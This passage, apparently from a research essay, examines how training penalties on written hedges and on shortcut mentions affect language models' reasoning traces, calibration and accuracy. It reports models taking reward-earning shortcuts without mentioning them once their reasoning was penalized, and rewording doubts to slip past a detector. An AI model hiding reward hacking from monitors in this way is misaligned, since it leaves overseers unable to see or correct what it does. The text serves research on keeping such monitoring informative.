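If signs of shortcuts in the solutions track how many the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

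Hedges are written signs of uncertainty, just as these mentions are written signs of shortcuts, and a penalty can remove either sign without changing what lies behind it. But a shortcut can earn a reward, so a model gains by taking one and not mentioning it. Being uncertain earns nothing, and the outcome reward still favours fewer errors, so a penalty on hedging gives the model no comparable reason to make more mistakes. Penalizing hedges may reduce accuracy more, though, because a hedge can lead to a useful check, while a mention of a shortcut may do little for the solution. Google's result is good evidence that penalties can make traces less informative, but it doesn't show how quickly hedging would disappear or how many errors would remain.

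Kim and colleagues found signs that the loss can extend beyond wording. After self-distillation, the DeepSeek model's average token entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248, even though it had become less accurate on competition problems. Doubt words have high entropy, at 1.34 on average, but they make up only about 1.4% of the tokens in ordinary traces. Removing them would lower the average by little more than 0.01, so most of the fall must have come from other tokens. Training that reduces written hedges might therefore also make token probabilities less useful as a warning of errors.

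A penalty can also favour behaviour that its detector misses. When experimenters blocked doubt words, models sometimes expressed the same doubts in other words, and training could make such substitutions permanent. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid the equivalent problem with shortcuts. When a monitor detects a shortcut, the method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which are removed after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented shortcuts the monitors couldn't detect. For hedging, the method would still need a monitor that could distinguish useless doubts from useful ones, or it would remove both.

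### More selective approaches

A developer could penalize only the checks a model makes after it has settled on an answer, since most of these change nothing. *First Try Matters* gives a rough idea of how much these checks help. Text after the first answer raised accuracy by 0.2 points per 1,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and 1.8 points on MATH-500. A length penalty as large as CARE's deducts the equivalent of 16 points per 1,000 tokens. Applied to these checks, it would discourage even those that removed 42% of the errors on MATH-500, so a suitable penalty would have to be many times smaller.

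The developer would also need a more reliable detector of settled answers than the one in *First Try Matters*. A model trained with such a penalty could learn to delay stating its answer and so keep checking without being penalized.

Developers could preserve the warning by rewarding doubt that matches the real chance of error. The model would state a confidence c between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the developer would subtract (c − y)² from its reward, where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.40 for stating 1 and 0.49 for stating 0.1. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance, so adding hedges helps the model only if its answers really are uncertain. However, this method covers only the final statement of confidence and wouldn't teach the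 model when to doubt a step halfway through.

*CEDAR-GRPO* trains models with a reward that averages three scores, one for a right answer, one for covering the evidence in the question, and one for reasoning from the evidence towards an explanation. A judge model assigns the last two. Across four models and 11 unseen tasks, such as diagnosing patients and debugging code, accuracy was 2.7 points higher on average than with a reward for right answers alone. In the one model whose traces the researchers analysed, backtracking and expressions of uncertainty also became more common, although the reward didn't score either.

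These tasks require finding the best explanation of incomplete evidence, so considering and rejecting alternatives may help more there than in mathematics. The extra backtracking may also be a side effect of better use of evidence rather than a cause of the gain. The reward also has a weakness, since a wrong answer with full marks from the judge scores 0.67, twice as much as a right answer with none.

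Developers could also use branching to measure a behaviour's effect before they choose a penalty, with starting points from both right and wrong attempts. Eight continuations with the behaviour and eight without it are far too few to judge a single starting point, because the standard deviation of the difference can be as much as 25 percentage points. Averaging over 400 starting points cuts it to about 1.3. The test would need 6,400 continuations, and more if developers had to wait for the model to backtrack unprompted.

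Since an average can hide opposite effects, developers could group the starting points by something the model or the training program can detect beforehand, such as whether the trace already contains an answer or how uncertain the next token is. With four groups of 100, the standard deviation within each would be about 2.5 percentage points. If backtracking gained 20 points in one group and nothing in another, a small penalty could remove the backtracking that doesn't help. Similar gains in every group would give developers no basis for a selective penalty.

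Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It might help show whether a decline in hedging came from the penalty or from the reward for right answers. Developers would also have to repeat the branching test during training, because a model's mistakes and its ability to detect them both change as it learns.
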